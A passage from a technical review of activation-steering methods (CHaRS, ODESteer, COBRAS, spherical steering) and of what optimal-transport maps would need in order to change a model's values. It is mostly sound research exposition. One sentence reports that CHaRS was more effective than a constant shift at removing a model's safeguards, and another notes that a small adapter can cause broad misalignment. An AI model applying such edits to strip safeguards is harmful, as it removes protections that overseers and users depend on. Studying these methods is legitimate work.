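| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 |

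A language model judge also rated the outputs of all three models as less toxic with CHaRS. CHaRS made the models slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text than Activation Transport did, and Gemma lost about one more percentage point on MMLU.

The table omits a constant shift, which matters because a shift-only version of Activation Transport had removed toxicity just as well as the full method. Abdullaev and colleagues did compare CHaRS with a constant shift for removing a model's safeguards, and CHaRS was more effective.

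They also steered an image generator, FLUX.1, towards two visual styles, cyberpunk and sketch. CHaRS produced the cyberpunk style at lower strengths than Activation Transport and kept the pictures closer to their captions. When 44 people compared pairs of images, they chose the CHaRS image as the better match to the style 54% of the time for cyberpunk and 79% for sketches, and as the better match to the caption 60% and 63% of the time. Still, in one set of images, strong steering turned a man standing in front of horses into a man standing in front of cars. Abdullaev and colleagues count this as preserving the meaning, since horses and cars are both means of transport.

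### Why the pairing drops out of the average

In October 2026, Makarov examined how much of CHaRS's effect comes from the difference of means. The answer starts with an identity. Multiply each displacement by its cluster's share and add them up:

$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,t_j-\sum_i p_i s_i=\sum_j q_j t_j-\sum_i p_i s_i=m_\nu-m_\mu.$$

The first equality holds because $p_i$ cancels the $1/p_i$ in the definition of $D_i$. The second holds because every target cluster receives exactly its share, so $\sum_i\pi_{ij}=q_j$. The third holds because the average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of all the points.

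The proof does not require the coupling to be optimal. Any pairing of the clusters, however poor, gives the same average displacement. In the example of sales and health, a completely blurred pairing sends both clusters to the midpoint $(5,0)$, with displacements $(5,1)$ and $(-5,-1)$. These are quite different from the optimal pairing's $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, but both sets average to zero.

Write $\Delta$ for the difference of means. Since the displacements average to $\Delta$ when weighted by cluster size, the push on a hidden state is

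$$\sum_i w_i(h)\,D_i=\Delta+\sum_i\big(w_i(h)-p_i\big)D_i.$$

CHaRS therefore differs from a constant shift only to the extent that the weights $w_i(h)$ differ from the cluster sizes $p_i$. If the two were equal for every hidden state, clustering and pairing would have no benefit over a constant shift.

With the settings in CHaRS's released code for toxicity, the edit is nearly the same as adding the difference of means to every token. The code fits four clusters to averages over whole texts but moves individual tokens. The four cluster averages lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is almost equally far from all four. For the typical token, the cluster weights differed from the cluster sizes by only 1.6 to 2.6%, and the average push differed from the difference of means by at most 2.7% of its length.

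Makarov then tested whether this small difference affects the generated text, using Gemma 2 2B and IBM's Granite 3.1 2B. When the map was applied at one layer with a strength of 2, CHaRS and the constant shift produced identical continuations for about half the prompts.

In the main test, Makarov applied the maps at every layer, using the code from Abdullaev and colleagues. He decided in advance to call CHaRS and the constant shift equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within 10% for toxicity and within 2% for perplexity. They met this criterion in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two strengths and two measures. The largest difference in toxicity was 3.1%, in Granite, where the constant shift did better.

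The intervals exclude all but small effects, so this is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference. However, Makarov fitted each map only once and didn't test Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, where Abdullaev and colleagues had reported the larger gains. The result also depends on fitting the clusters to averages of texts. When Makarov fitted the same four clusters to the last token of each text, CHaRS left 34% less toxicity than the matching constant shift in Granite at strength 3, but there was no clear difference in Gemma.

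### Thirty-two clusters of tokens

The identity also suggests how to build a clustered map that doesn't reduce to a constant shift. Makarov fitted 32 clusters to about 30,000 individual tokens on each side, used a sharp pairing, and made the weights fall off quickly with distance so that each token's mapping depended mainly on its nearest clusters.

At strength 3, this map left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the constant shift in Gemma and 51 to 61% less in Granite, across three random starting points for the clustering. The constant shift had already removed 76 to 85% of the toxicity, so the further reduction applies only to the remaining 15 to 24%. Out of 3,000 continuations, the number that scored at least 0.5 for toxicity fell from 50 to 26 in Gemma and from 128 to 30 in Granite. At strength 1, there was no significant difference.

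A stronger map will usually remove more toxicity but also damage the text more, so Makarov also compared the two maps at equal toxicity. To match the clustered map, the constant shift needed a strength of about 3.7 in Gemma and 4.4 in Granite. At those strengths, the more flexible clustered map had lower perplexity than the constant shift, by 7% in Gemma and 12.5% in Granite. The work on affine maps lacked this comparison.

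The size of the advantage depends on which classifier measures toxicity. The figures so far come from toxic-bert, a classifier trained on comments from the same collection that Makarov used to fit the maps. The map might therefore be particularly good at removing what toxic-bert detects. The table shows, for each of three classifiers, how much less toxicity the clustered map left than the constant shift did.

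| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | 16% | 39% | 29% | 61% |
| Offensive language | 3% | 9% | 7% | 18% |
| ToxiGen | 12% | 21% | 28% | 56% |

In Granite, all three classifiers confirmed the advantage at both strengths. In Gemma, the offensive-language classifier confirmed it only at strength 3, and the ToxiGen classifier, which targets implicit hatred, didn't confirm it at either strength. Makarov suggests that much of the gain may come from removing swear words and slurs.

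### A nearly constant map that also helps

A second map makes these results harder to interpret. Makarov kept the same 32 clusters and pairing but weighted all the clusters nearly equally, regardless of their size or where the token was. Every token then received almost exactly the same push. Because the weights ignored cluster size, the identity no longer tied this push to the difference of means, and the distance between the two was 15 to 18% of the length of the difference of means.

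At strength 2, this nearly constant map left 22% less toxicity than the difference of means in Gemma and 14% less in Granite. At strength 3, it left about 30% less in both, partly because it pushed 4 to 10% further in the same direction at both strengths. At equal toxicity, its text was clearly more fluent than text from the difference of means only in Granite at strength 3.

So some of the clustered map's advantage may not come from treating tokens differently. In Granite, the clustered map beat the nearly constant one at both strengths. In Gemma, the two maps showed no clear difference on toxic-bert, and the nearly constant map did about as well on the other two classifiers (8% against 9% for offensive language, and 25% against 21% for ToxiGen). The maps also differ in two settings, so even the Granite result doesn't isolate the benefit of treating tokens differently. A cleaner test, which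 Makarov didn't try, would compare the clustered map with a single vector equal to its average push.

Shifting by the difference of means brings two distributions closest together, but these results also show that it does not necessarily change behaviour the most.

Makarov also found that most of the largest clusters contained common words such as "the" and "of", while those with the longest displacements contained profanity, slurs and strings of repeated symbols. The clusters grouped tokens more by their role in the text than by the subject of the comment. This works for toxicity, which often depends on a single word, but would work less well for values, because a cluster of function words would include tokens from both sales chats and condolence letters, which a map for values must treat differently.

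The pairing had to be sharp. With the value of $\varepsilon$ from CHaRS's code and everything else unchanged, the 32-cluster map broke the text at strength 3, reducing some continuations to scattered full stops. The example of sales and health suggests why, since a blurred pairing gives sales chats the displacement $(5,1)$, which moves them halfway to being health chats. Makarov gives a similar explanation, but hasn't tested it, that a large $\varepsilon$ moves every cluster toward the same central point, so the push removes whatever made a token's cluster distinctive. The broken text also scored as less toxic, so toxicity scores alone would have made the worst map look like an improvement.

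### Following a direction in small steps

The constant shift and CHaRS both move a hidden state in one jump. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, criticise this reliance on single steps because it fails to capture complex patterns in how activations are distributed. They treat steering as a differential equation,

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=v(h),$$

where $v(h)$ gives the direction in which a hidden state at $h$ should move. Euler's method solves such an equation approximately by taking small steps and recalculating the direction after each one. Adding a steering vector amounts to a single Euler step. If $v$ is the same everywhere, a hundred small steps end in the same place as one large one, so extra steps can help only if the direction changes along the way.

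To choose the direction, ODESteer borrows from control theory. As *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) notes, it uses barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system inside a safe region. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, describe how this works in practice. ODESteer estimates the log-density ratio

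$$\log\frac{p_+(h)}{p_-(h)},$$

which is high where hidden states with the desired behaviour are common and those without it are rare. It does so by training a logistic classifier on products of the hidden state's coordinates, compressed to a manageable number. Then it moves uphill on this estimate in steps of equal length.

If both distributions are Gaussian with the identity matrix as covariance, the uphill direction is $m_+-m_-$ everywhere, and ODESteer becomes difference-of-means steering. With different covariances, the direction depends on $h$. For the earlier one-dimensional example, with source $N(0,1)$ and target $N(3,0.25)$, the slope of the log-density ratio is

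$$-\frac{h-3}{0.25}+h=12-3h.$$

The slope of this ratio is positive below 4 and negative above it, so following it uphill would eventually move every point to 4. Transport would instead spread the points around the target's mean of 3. The ratio peaks beyond that mean because the source has hardly any points there.

ODESteer avoids this by stopping every hidden state after the same fixed distance, so only the direction of movement can vary. In one dimension, with a distance of 3, the points $-1$, 0 and 1 would go to 2, 3 and 4, as they would under the best constant shift.

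In a steering vector field, which Makarov attributes to Li and colleagues, the direction of the push depends on the hidden state. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network to produce the velocity from the hidden state, the time along the path and a short written description of the concept. The paths can curve and can differ between tokens. A constant steering vector is the special case in which the velocity depends only on the concept.

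### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector usually changes a hidden state's length as well as its direction. Without steering, lengths at a given layer vary little. In the four models that Dalili and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of the length at the last token was 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. Steering can therefore produce unusual lengths, and some methods prevent this by rotating hidden states.

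Spherical steering (You, Deng and Chen) rotates each hidden state part of the way towards the difference of means, then restores its original length. The angle depends on the state's initial direction, and states that already point in the desired direction turn less. Fitting the direction requires no more than fitting a constant shift, since both use the same two means.

Suppose a hidden state is $(0,5)$ and the difference of means points along the first axis. Adding $(3,0)$ gives $(3,5)$, which is longer than before. Rotating until the first coordinate is 3 gives $(3,4)$, which has the original length of 5. However, the second coordinate has fallen from 5 to 4, although nobody asked for it to change. If the first coordinate recorded how much honesty was at stake and the second recorded kindness, the rotation would have weakened the case for kindness as well as strengthening the case for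 honesty. (In the tests by Abootorabi and colleagues, a rotation method also matched Schwartz's circle of values slightly less well than the difference of means did.)

### Steering with a Schrödinger bridge

Dalili and colleagues' own method, COBRAS, combines rotation, small steps and transport. It starts from the Schrödinger bridge problem, here posed for particles drifting at random over a sphere. We know the particles' initial and final distributions, and random drift alone would not have produced the final distribution. The Schrödinger bridge is the random motion that connects the two distributions while departing as little as possible from pure drift.

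With finitely many recorded hidden states, COBRAS finds the start and end points of the bridge by solving the same kind of entropy-regularised transport problem as CHaRS. It pairs individual examples instead of clusters and uses the squared angle between two hidden states as the cost.

During generation, COBRAS computes an average direction towards the desired examples and subtracts an average direction towards the undesired ones. Examples closer to the current hidden state get more weight, and the pairing also affects the weights. COBRAS then moves the hidden state a small step along the sphere in this direction and repeats the calculation.

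A separate factor controls how far it moves:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{2\kappa\cos\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the hidden state and the difference of means, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the factor changes. With $\kappa=2$, a hidden state with $\cos\theta=-0.5$ gets a factor of 0.88, and one with $\cos\theta=0.5$ gets 0.12.

As $\varepsilon$ grows, the pairing becomes uniform and COBRAS's direction approaches the slope of a log-density ratio, much like ODESteer's. The transport problem therefore only adjusts the weights of the examples. The bridge carries one distribution onto the other, but COBRAS doesn't follow it exactly. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown their practical rule to be optimal.

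### Gains over a constant shift

Dalili and colleagues tested COBRAS on four models alongside seven earlier methods, including a constant shift, ODESteer and spherical steering. They scored each method on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative answers, since a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. They also measured the average toxicity of continuations on a scale from 0 to 1.

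| Test | No steering | Constant shift | ODESteer | Spherical steering | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True × informative (%), Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 32.1 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| True × informative (%), Mistral 7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| True × informative (%), Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| True × informative (%), Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 69.7 |
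| Toxicity, Falcon 7B | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.188 | 0.147 | 0.138 |
| Toxicity, Mistral 7B | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| Toxicity, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.114 |

The constant shift achieved most of the improvement in truthfulness in every model except Qwen, where no method gained more than five points. ODESteer beat it by 1.5 to 2 points in three models, about as much as the scores varied between runs, and did clearly worse in Falcon. Spherical steering made answers more truthful but less informative. In Llama, 87% of its answers were true and 76% were informative, compared with 68% and 93% for the constant shift. COBRAS had the best average in all four models, beating the constant shift by 2.0 to 7.1 points. It also had the best average in all four on a test of helpfulness.

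More flexible maps didn't always work better. Activation Transport, which rescales every coordinate, scored lower on truthfulness than the constant shift in three of the four models, and was 20 points behind in Mistral.

The toxicity scores are harder to compare, because the methods damaged the text by different amounts. In Falcon, the constant shift had by far the lowest toxicity, but it raised perplexity from about 15 to 76. In Qwen it raised perplexity from 22 to 28, while ODESteer left perplexity unchanged but removed much less toxicity. COBRAS's results are more convincing, since it matched the constant shift's toxicity in Qwen with a perplexity of only 24. Even so, Dalili and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal toxicity or fluency, as Makarov did, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the strength of each edit.

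### Deciding when to steer

A map fitted to questions about common misconceptions should not change how a model does arithmetic, but a constant shift applies to every prompt. COBRAS addresses this with a support score that measures how well the recorded examples cover a new prompt. At the prompt's last token, COBRAS computes one weighted sum over nearby undesired examples and another over nearby desired ones, then multiplies the two. The score is high only if the prompt is close to examples of both kinds.

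COBRAS compares this score with the scores of a set of ordinary prompts from the same task. Let $r$ be the share of those prompts that have more support than the new one. The strength of steering is multiplied by

$$g=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-r}{1-c}\Big\},$$

where $c$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. With $c=0.9$, a prompt with less support than 95% of the ordinary ones gets half the usual strength, and one with less support than all of them isn't steered at all.

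After fitting the methods on TruthfulQA, Dalili and colleagues tested three of the models on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Several methods lowered accuracy a lot, while COBRAS kept it close to that of the unsteered model. In Qwen, ODESteer did about as well as COBRAS.

Most of this protection seems to come from the gate rather than the shape of the map. Dalili and colleagues also built a simpler gate, based on how far a prompt is from the nearest undesired examples, and added it to the constant shift, ODESteer, spherical steering and COBRAS in Llama. With the gate, all four methods kept MMLU and GSM8K accuracy close to normal but lost 1.8 to 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. COBRAS still scored highest, but only 1.9 points above spherical steering. Someone who mainly wants fewer side effects could therefore keep the constant shift and add a gate. This would also be faster,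 because COBRAS slowed generation by 32% with all its examples, or by 7% with a quarter of them and only two steps.

For changing values, though, a gate like this has a serious drawback: it turns steering off in situations unlike the examples, even when the value should apply there. An honesty edit fitted to laptop sales might do nothing when the model has to report that its code failed a test. The gate treats that case like an arithmetic problem, where the edit should do nothing, because it measures only how familiar a prompt is, not whether honesty is at stake.

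## What a transport map for values would require

Researchers have fitted transport maps to toxicity, truthfulness, topics and style. To fit one to a change in values, they would need target hidden states, a rule for pairing old states with new ones, a measure of distance that reflects conduct, and enough examples. The map would also have to keep working when the model reads text it wrote with the map applied.

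### Where the target comes from

Suppose we want a model to give honesty twice its current weight. The easiest target hidden states to collect come from running the model on text that expresses honesty, but these reflect the text more than the model's own values. To predict what an honest speaker will say next, a model has to represent that speaker's honesty, whatever weight it gives to honesty itself, just as a dishonest novelist can write an honest character. Most honest text also doesn't show what the speaker gave up for honesty.

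A researcher could instead prompt the model to weigh honesty more heavily and record its hidden states while it replies. Before fitting a map, the researcher can test the prompted model on dilemmas to see whether it makes the intended trade-offs. If it does, the map would turn the prompt's effect into a lasting edit. However, the hidden states also reflect that the model is following an instruction, and Han and colleagues found that this part of a vector can make a model more obedient in general.

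The best target would be a model trained to have the value. Anyone who has such a model can use it directly, but a map that copies it might still be useful, since a small map is easy to remove and study. Even a perfect copy of the hidden states at one layer might not reproduce the trained model's behavior, because training may also have changed the later layers.

Transport is a way of guessing which old point became which new one, and there is also little need for it with a trained model. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman, 2025) gives an example from biology, where measuring a cell destroys it. Biologists can sample a tissue at two times but can't follow any single cell, so they assume that the cells changed as little as possible over a short period. Measuring a language model doesn't destroy it, so researchers can get the pairs directly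 by running the same prompt through the original and the trained model, then fit the map with ordinary regression. They can do the same for one model with and without an extra instruction.

### Pairing by situation

Separate collections of text provide no such pairs. At most they come with labels for the situation, such as a sale or a question about health. Conditional transport uses these labels to find a separate map for each situation $s$, from the old states $\mu_s$ to the new states $\nu_s$. *Error Analysis of Triangular Optimal Transport Maps for Filtering* (2025) describes the whole map as these separate maps glued together. If $p_s$ is the share of prompts from situation $s$, the squared conditional distance is

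$$\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu_s).$$

Suppose a model has honesty scores of −2 and −1 in two sales chats, and 1 and 3 in two health chats. If its behavior later reverses, the sales scores become 1 and 3 and the health scores become −2 and −1.

| Situation | Score before | After the overall map | After the conditional map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Sale | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Health | 1 | 1 | −2 |
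| Health | 3 | 3 | −1 |

The overall distance is zero and the overall map leaves every score unchanged, as in the earlier example where two groups swapped places. The conditional map moves the scores by 3, 4, 3 and 4, which gives a squared distance of 12.5.

Kerrigan, Migliorini and Smyth (2024), in *Dynamical Conditional Optimal Transport through Simulation-Free Flows*, prove that the conditional distance is never smaller than the overall distance, and that there is no limit to how many times larger it can be. Even a tiny overall distance therefore does not guarantee faithful conduct.

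The paper works out a Gaussian case that we can apply to honesty. Let one standard normal variable be how much honesty is at stake, and another be how honestly the model acts. The two are unrelated before the change and have a correlation of 0.8 after it. The distribution of conduct stays the same, so the distance between its old and new versions is zero. The squared distance between the old and new joint distributions of stakes and conduct is 0.42, and the squared conditional distance is 0.80.

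Ordinary optimal maps don't generally keep the situation fixed. A conditional map does, but it lets the situation influence how far the conduct moves. This one-way influence makes the map's matrix of derivatives asymmetric, whereas *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (2026) points out that the gradient of a convex function always has a symmetric one. As the penalty for changing the situation grows, the ordinary optimal map approaches the conditional one.

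A conditional transport map can be as simple as a rank-one edit. In the poem example, the shear that doubled the weight on honesty wasn't optimal overall. But among cases with the same amount of honesty at stake, it adds the same amount to every score, and a constant shift is always optimal. So the shear is the conditional transport map when the label is the amount of honesty at stake.

Brenier's theorem applies separately to each situation in a short list. For a continuous range of situations, such as every possible cost of a fault, *Learning sufficient low-dimensional structures through conditional optimal transport* (2026) gives a theorem that an essentially unique optimal map exists for almost every situation. This theorem assumes that the starting states have the same distribution in every situation, which is unlikely in a language model.

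Finding the right labels is harder. Within each situation the map still pairs points by distance alone, so with a label as broad as "sale", it could produce the same errors as overall transport when one fault costs \$50 and another \$500. Finer labels leave fewer examples for each. Kerrigan and colleagues note that a situation may have only one example, or none, so a method has to share information between situations.

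The edited model also has to recognise the situation while it runs. In COBRAS, Dalili and colleagues pair hidden states by how close they are, without labels for what is at stake, even though its full name includes "conditional". One of two nearby hidden states could come from a sale with a trivial fault and the other from a sale with a dangerous one.

### A distance that tracks conduct

Ordinary distance takes no account of how strongly the later layers respond to a move. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure a move by how much it changes the model's prediction of the next token. Let $J$ be the Jacobian that links small changes in the current hidden state to changes in the final one. Let $H$ be the covariance, under the current prediction, of the vectors that turn the final hidden state into token scores. For a small push $\delta$, the change in the prediction is approximately

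$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J,$$

where the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions, $G$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and a concept's score rises equally along both dimensions. The pushes $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.01, 0.99)$ both raise the score by 1, but the first changes the prediction by 12.6 and the second by only 0.5.

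In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that $G$ differed by more than 97% from the nearest matrix that treats all directions alike. They then steered three models to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs". For the same change, the difference of means disturbed unrelated predictions more than their method did in about 70% of cases. The median ratio of its disturbance to theirs was 1.4 in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 in Llama 3 8B and 1.8 in Qwen3 8B. In the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models, correcting the distance gave no significant advantage.

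The earlier result that the difference of means is the best constant shift holds under any fixed weighting of directions, but $G$ changes from one hidden state to the next. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that states close together in ordinary distance may therefore be far apart in their effect on predictions, and vice versa. If distance is measured by effect on predictions, the best constant shift may be a different vector.

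*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) argues that two hidden states should have zero distance between them if they lead to the same distribution of outputs. The principle is sensible, but the next token is too narrow an output for comparing values. "The battery is fine" and "The battery is OK" differ by one token but are equally honest, while a truthful reply and a misleading one may both begin with "The". Two states can also predict the same next token but pass different information to later tokens through attention.

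A distance for values would have to compare whole replies and count only differences in the tradeoffs the model makes. Researchers could estimate it by generating many replies from each state in many dilemmas and having a judge record the choices. This is possible but slow, and the judge would already need to recognise the value.

### How many examples a map needs

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the kind of map. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, the simplest maps have these numbers to fit:

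| Map | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| Constant shift | 4,096 |
| Rank-one map | 8,192 |
| Scale and shift for each coordinate | 8,192 |
| Symmetric matrix and shift | about 8.4 million |
| Any matrix and shift | about 16.8 million |

Five hundred examples contain about two million numbers, too few to determine a 4,096-by-4,096 symmetric matrix. After subtracting their mean, the examples vary along at most 499 directions, so their covariance is zero along at least 3,597 others. Anyone fitting a map to these examples has to assume how it acts in those other directions, for instance that it leaves them unchanged.

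More recordings would solve this for affine maps. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that in the Gaussian case, the error depends mainly on the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. Their result requires at least about as many source examples as dimensions and assumes that no direction has a variance close to zero. The second condition limits how low the effective rank can be. For example, if every direction had at least a hundredth of the largest variance, the effective rank would be at least 41. Recording ten thousand hidden states takes little time, so fitting an affine map is feasible if someone can supply enough target examples.

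For more general maps, the theory is much less encouraging. Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, worked out how quickly the best possible method can learn an optimal map from $n$ examples of each distribution. In the hardest case, with $d$ dimensions, the squared error falls no faster than

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha-2+d)}.$$

$\alpha$ measures the map's smoothness, roughly how many times one can differentiate it without the derivatives becoming too large. At $\alpha = 1$ the rate is $n^{-2/d}$. The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error.

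| Dimensions | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4,096 | over $10^{616}$ | over $10^{205}$ | over $10^{61}$ |

To show why, their proof divides the space into small cells and considers a map with a tiny bump in some cells but not others. A method can find the bumps only if it has data about each cell. Even with only two cells along each of the 4,096 axes, there are $2^{4096}$ cells.

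A cleverer method wouldn't avoid the problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a simple method that pairs the examples optimally and sends each new point where its nearest example went. This method achieves the best rate for $\alpha = 1$, up to a logarithmic factor.

The map may not be smooth. If the starting states form one connected cloud and the target states form two separate ones, such as one for telling the customer and one for keeping quiet, the optimal map has to split the cloud. The known guarantees for such maps are even weaker. Blurring the pairing, as CHaRS does, reduces the error in proportion to $1/n$ in any number of dimensions, but one then learns the blurred map, and in Makarov's experiment too much blur broke the text.

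These rates describe the hardest maps in a very large class, and the map for a particular value could be much easier. Ponnoprat and Imaizumi (2025), in *Minimax Rates of Estimation for Optimal Transport Map between Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, show what would make it easier. With infinitely many dimensions and maps that are only twice differentiable, the error falls as slowly as a power of $\log n$. But if the map varies less and less along successive coordinates, it can fall as a power of $n$. In one of their classes, coordinate $i$ has a smoothness $a_i$, and the squared error falls roughly as

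$$n^{-2/(2+A)}, \qquad A = \sum_i \frac{1}{a_i}.$$

If the smoothness doubles with each coordinate, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on, then $A = 1$, and halving the error takes only 2.8 times as much data. The amount of data needed depends on how many directions actually affect the map.

Hidden states might also already occupy few dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose hidden states have 768 to 2,048 dimensions, and estimated that the states lie near a curved surface with at most about 19 to 22. According to *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026), the difficulty of estimating a Wasserstein distance depends on the simpler of the two distributions, so only one of them would need to have few dimensions. For maps, though, Balakrishnan and colleagues describe this only as a conjecture, with good results in special cases such as a target made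 of finitely many points.

These estimates of intrinsic dimension are doubtful. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) points out that a network's layers can't increase the true dimension of the data, yet the usual estimates rise over the early layers. The estimates are also far too low when the true dimension is high. The true dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero, because they are isolated points, but those points can still spread out in thousands of directions. The paper suggests that the estimates mostly reflect how evenly variance is spread over directions, so a figure of 20 isn't a reliable guide to how much data a map needs.

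### Edits that change their own input

Researchers fit a map to hidden states recorded without it. Once the map is running, it changes the inputs to later layers and the text that the model generates and then processes as context. After three honest replies, for example, the model's hidden states already reflect those replies, and the map may push the model further than anyone intended.

Suppose each reply carries over half of the previous reply's extra tilt towards honesty, and the edit adds 1 more to every reply. The tilt is 1 in the first reply, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. If nine tenths carried over, it would approach 10, so an edit with the right effect on single replies could be far too strong by the twentieth turn.

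Activation Transport handles the same problem between layers by fitting each map with the earlier ones in place, and LinEAS does so by training the maps together. To handle it across a conversation, researchers could let the edited model talk, record its new hidden states, refit the map, and repeat until the map stops changing. They would also need the target model's hidden states for the conversations the edited model produces. They could get these by running a trained target model on the same conversations, but not from a fixed collection of honest texts.

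### Learning from outputs

Fine-tuning avoids several of these demands. A researcher collects dilemmas with the right reply to each, or a way of scoring replies, and training adjusts the weights to make good replies more likely. Fine-tuning needs no target hidden states, because training can use whatever internal changes produce the right output. Each reply belongs to a particular prompt, so the data is already paired by situation. Distance is measured between outputs and can cover the whole reply.

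Fine-tuning still requires someone to decide what the model should do when disclosing a fault would cost the customer \$50 or \$500, and to cover enough situations. Ordinary fine-tuning on written examples also has the feedback problem, because the model practises on other people's text. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem by scoring the model's own replies. Fine-tuning can teach a narrow rule about laptops as easily as a fixed vector can. Rodríguez and colleagues add that it takes more computation and can damage other abilities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that adapters trained on preferred replies did somewhat better than steering vectors, but they didn't establish that the model's own values had changed.

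Rodríguez and colleagues note that their transport maps can be merged into the model's linear layers. If a layer computes $Wx$ and the map then multiplies each coordinate by a scale and adds a shift, the result is the same as a layer with rescaled rows and a new bias. The main difference from fine-tuning is that the scales and shifts are chosen using two sets of hidden states rather than the quality of the model's replies.

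### Whether a modest map is enough

One could conclude that a map that met all these demands would amount to training. It would need labelled dilemmas, a distance based on replies, and repeated refitting on the edited model's own text. The richest existing maps already resemble training. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a separate network to turn random noise into hidden states that match a written description. Its main target could be "an honest reply" as easily as "a cheerful one". But the network learns that target from text, so a better map wouldn't fix a poor target.

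The opposing view is that values vary along few directions, so a modest map would be enough. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that influence the next token was 2% to 17% of the total, or roughly 15 to 130. In the two larger models, it was below 0.2%, or about eight directions, in the early and middle layers, although the researchers' approximation kept only 50 directions to begin with. A single rank-one adapter can also cause broad misalignment, which suggests that a small edit can have wide effects.

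But Wang and colleagues measured the directions that matter at one hidden state at a time, and these may differ between states. A map can also involve few directions without being simple. No constant shift can produce the exchange between sales and health, even though it takes place in only two dimensions. Few directions would make a map easier to learn, but someone would still have to supply the right target and pairing. The two views therefore differ mainly on whether a small map, fitted to some situations, would give the right trade-offs in others.

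An experiment could settle this for a particular model and value. Researchers would fine-tune a copy of the model on dilemmas from many kinds of situation until it gives honesty twice the weight, and check the exchange rate on new dilemmas. They would then run the same prompts, drawn from half the kinds of situation, through both models and fit maps from the original model's hidden states to the fine-tuned model's. The maps would range from a constant shift, through matrices of rank 1, 8, 64 and 512, to a small network. Researchers would insert each map into the original model and test it on dilemmas from the other half.

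Two controls would be important. Copying the trained model's hidden states into the original at the same layer would show the most that any map at that layer could achieve. If the exchange rate stayed the same, the change in values would lie in later layers, and a better map wouldn't help. The researchers should also train maps of the same sizes on the quality of replies, to separate the effect of a map's form from that of what it is trained on.

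The modest view would be right for that value if a rank-8 map fitted to hidden states reproduced, say, 90% of the change in the exchange rate in new kinds of situation, and still did so after twenty turns of conversation. If the necessary rank kept rising as the researchers added kinds of situation, or if only the maps trained on replies worked, the map would offer little that training doesn't. A success would justify repeating the experiment with hidden states from a prompted model, to see whether the fine-tuning was necessary.
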